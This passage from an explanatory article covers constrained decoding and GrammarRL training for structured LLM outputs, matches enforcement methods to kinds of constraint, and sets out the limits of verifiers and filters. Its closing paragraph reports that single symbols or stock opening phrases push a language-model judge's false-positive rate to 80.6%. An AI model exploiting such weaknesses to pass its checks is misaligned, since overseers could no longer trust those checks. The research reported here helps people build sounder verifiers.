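1. For each input, the policy writes three answers under the mask. Beam search, also under the mask, adds a fourth.
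2. A frozen copy of the base model scores each answer without the mask. The direct score is the answer's average log-probability per token, given the input. The reverse score is the input's average log-probability per token, given the answer.
3. The reward combines the two scores with equal weight after putting them on a common scale.
4. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. The optimizer updates the policy, with a KL penalty.

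The direct score discourages answers that are valid but that the base model considers very unlikely. One task was to translate English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language. For one sentence, the base model gave "THE" a probability of 82% as the first token. The mask then allowed only glosses that begin with those letters, and the model wrote the gloss for "therefore". After training, the model avoided this mistake.

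The reverse score discourages answers that carry little information. When Tuccio and colleagues used only the direct score to train a 1-billion-parameter model to extract names from text, the model left blank 23.7% of the fields it should have filled, up from 8.6% before training. The grammar always allows an empty field, so the mask could not prevent this.

The table compares decoding methods on the glosses, classifying research abstracts and extracting names. All the methods used a mask. The scores are BLEU for the glosses and, for the other tasks, F1, which penalizes both missing and incorrect labels.

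| Task and model size | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Greedy decoding after GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training improved greedy decoding by an average of 9.8 points across the three tasks and three model sizes. On glosses and abstracts, greedy decoding with the trained model also beat beam search with the untrained model, although beam search takes about three times as much computation per answer. On names, beam search remained better at every model size.

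Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Training took 5 to 18 hours on one H100 GPU, and a new grammar requires new training. The mask also has to stay on after training.

### Matching the method to the constraint

The available methods depend mainly on when a program can check the constraint. A mask needs a rule that works on unfinished text, while rejection sampling needs only a check on the finished text. Some structural rules can be checked only once the text is finished. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to write business process diagrams in JSON. Wherever a process splits into branches, the diagram must have a matching point where they join. A diagram can be valid JSON and still break this rule.

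| When a program can check | Examples | Enforcement | What training can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| On partial text | Banned or required words, length limits, supported JSON schemas | Masking, Ctrl-G, CARS or rejection sampling | Better content under the mask, as in GrammarRL |
| Only on finished text | A total that must match a list, matching splits and joins in a diagram, a program that must pass its tests | Verifier with rejection sampling and a fallback | Fewer rejected attempts, as in GUARD |
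| Only by judgment | Friendly tone, no insults, a faithful summary | No guarantee; a discriminator, language-model judge or person can filter outputs | Fewer violations, within the limits of the judge that supplies the reward |

Many tasks combine several kinds of requirement. An invoice may need valid JSON, a total that matches its items and a polite message to the customer. A mask can enforce the format and a verifier can reject a wrong total, while training makes the model more likely to meet each requirement. Verma notes that developers still need to validate outputs after constrained decoding, because the mask does not cover rules that compare one field with another.

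### What a filter guarantees

A filter guarantees only what its check measures. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD can return undesirable text if the check doesn't accurately measure the real requirement. In one story that passed the check, a badly behaved boy becomes good, and the last sentence is "This gift has made a huge difference to my son." The classifier scored the sentence as positive, but nothing earlier in the story mentions a gift or the narrator's son.

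Retrying cannot fix errors that the tests miss. If a third of the programs that pass a problem's tests are faulty, a third of the programs the system returns for that problem will be faulty, no matter how many attempts it allows.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming problems. On one benchmark, they sampled at least 200 solutions per problem from each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. As a result, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries.

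Longer searches are also riskier, because problems that need many attempts tend to be harder and produce more false passes. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm from faulty programs, the best limit on attempts was often fewer than ten, even if computation was free. If a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best limit for some weak models was zero.

Learned judges can be even less reliable as filters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic checks, reports that a language model checking mathematics answers produced 33.6% false positives. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false-positive rate of Llama-3-70B, an older model, to 80.6%. Requiring several judges to agree helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. According to the survey, nine leading models provided only about as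 much evidence as two independent ones.
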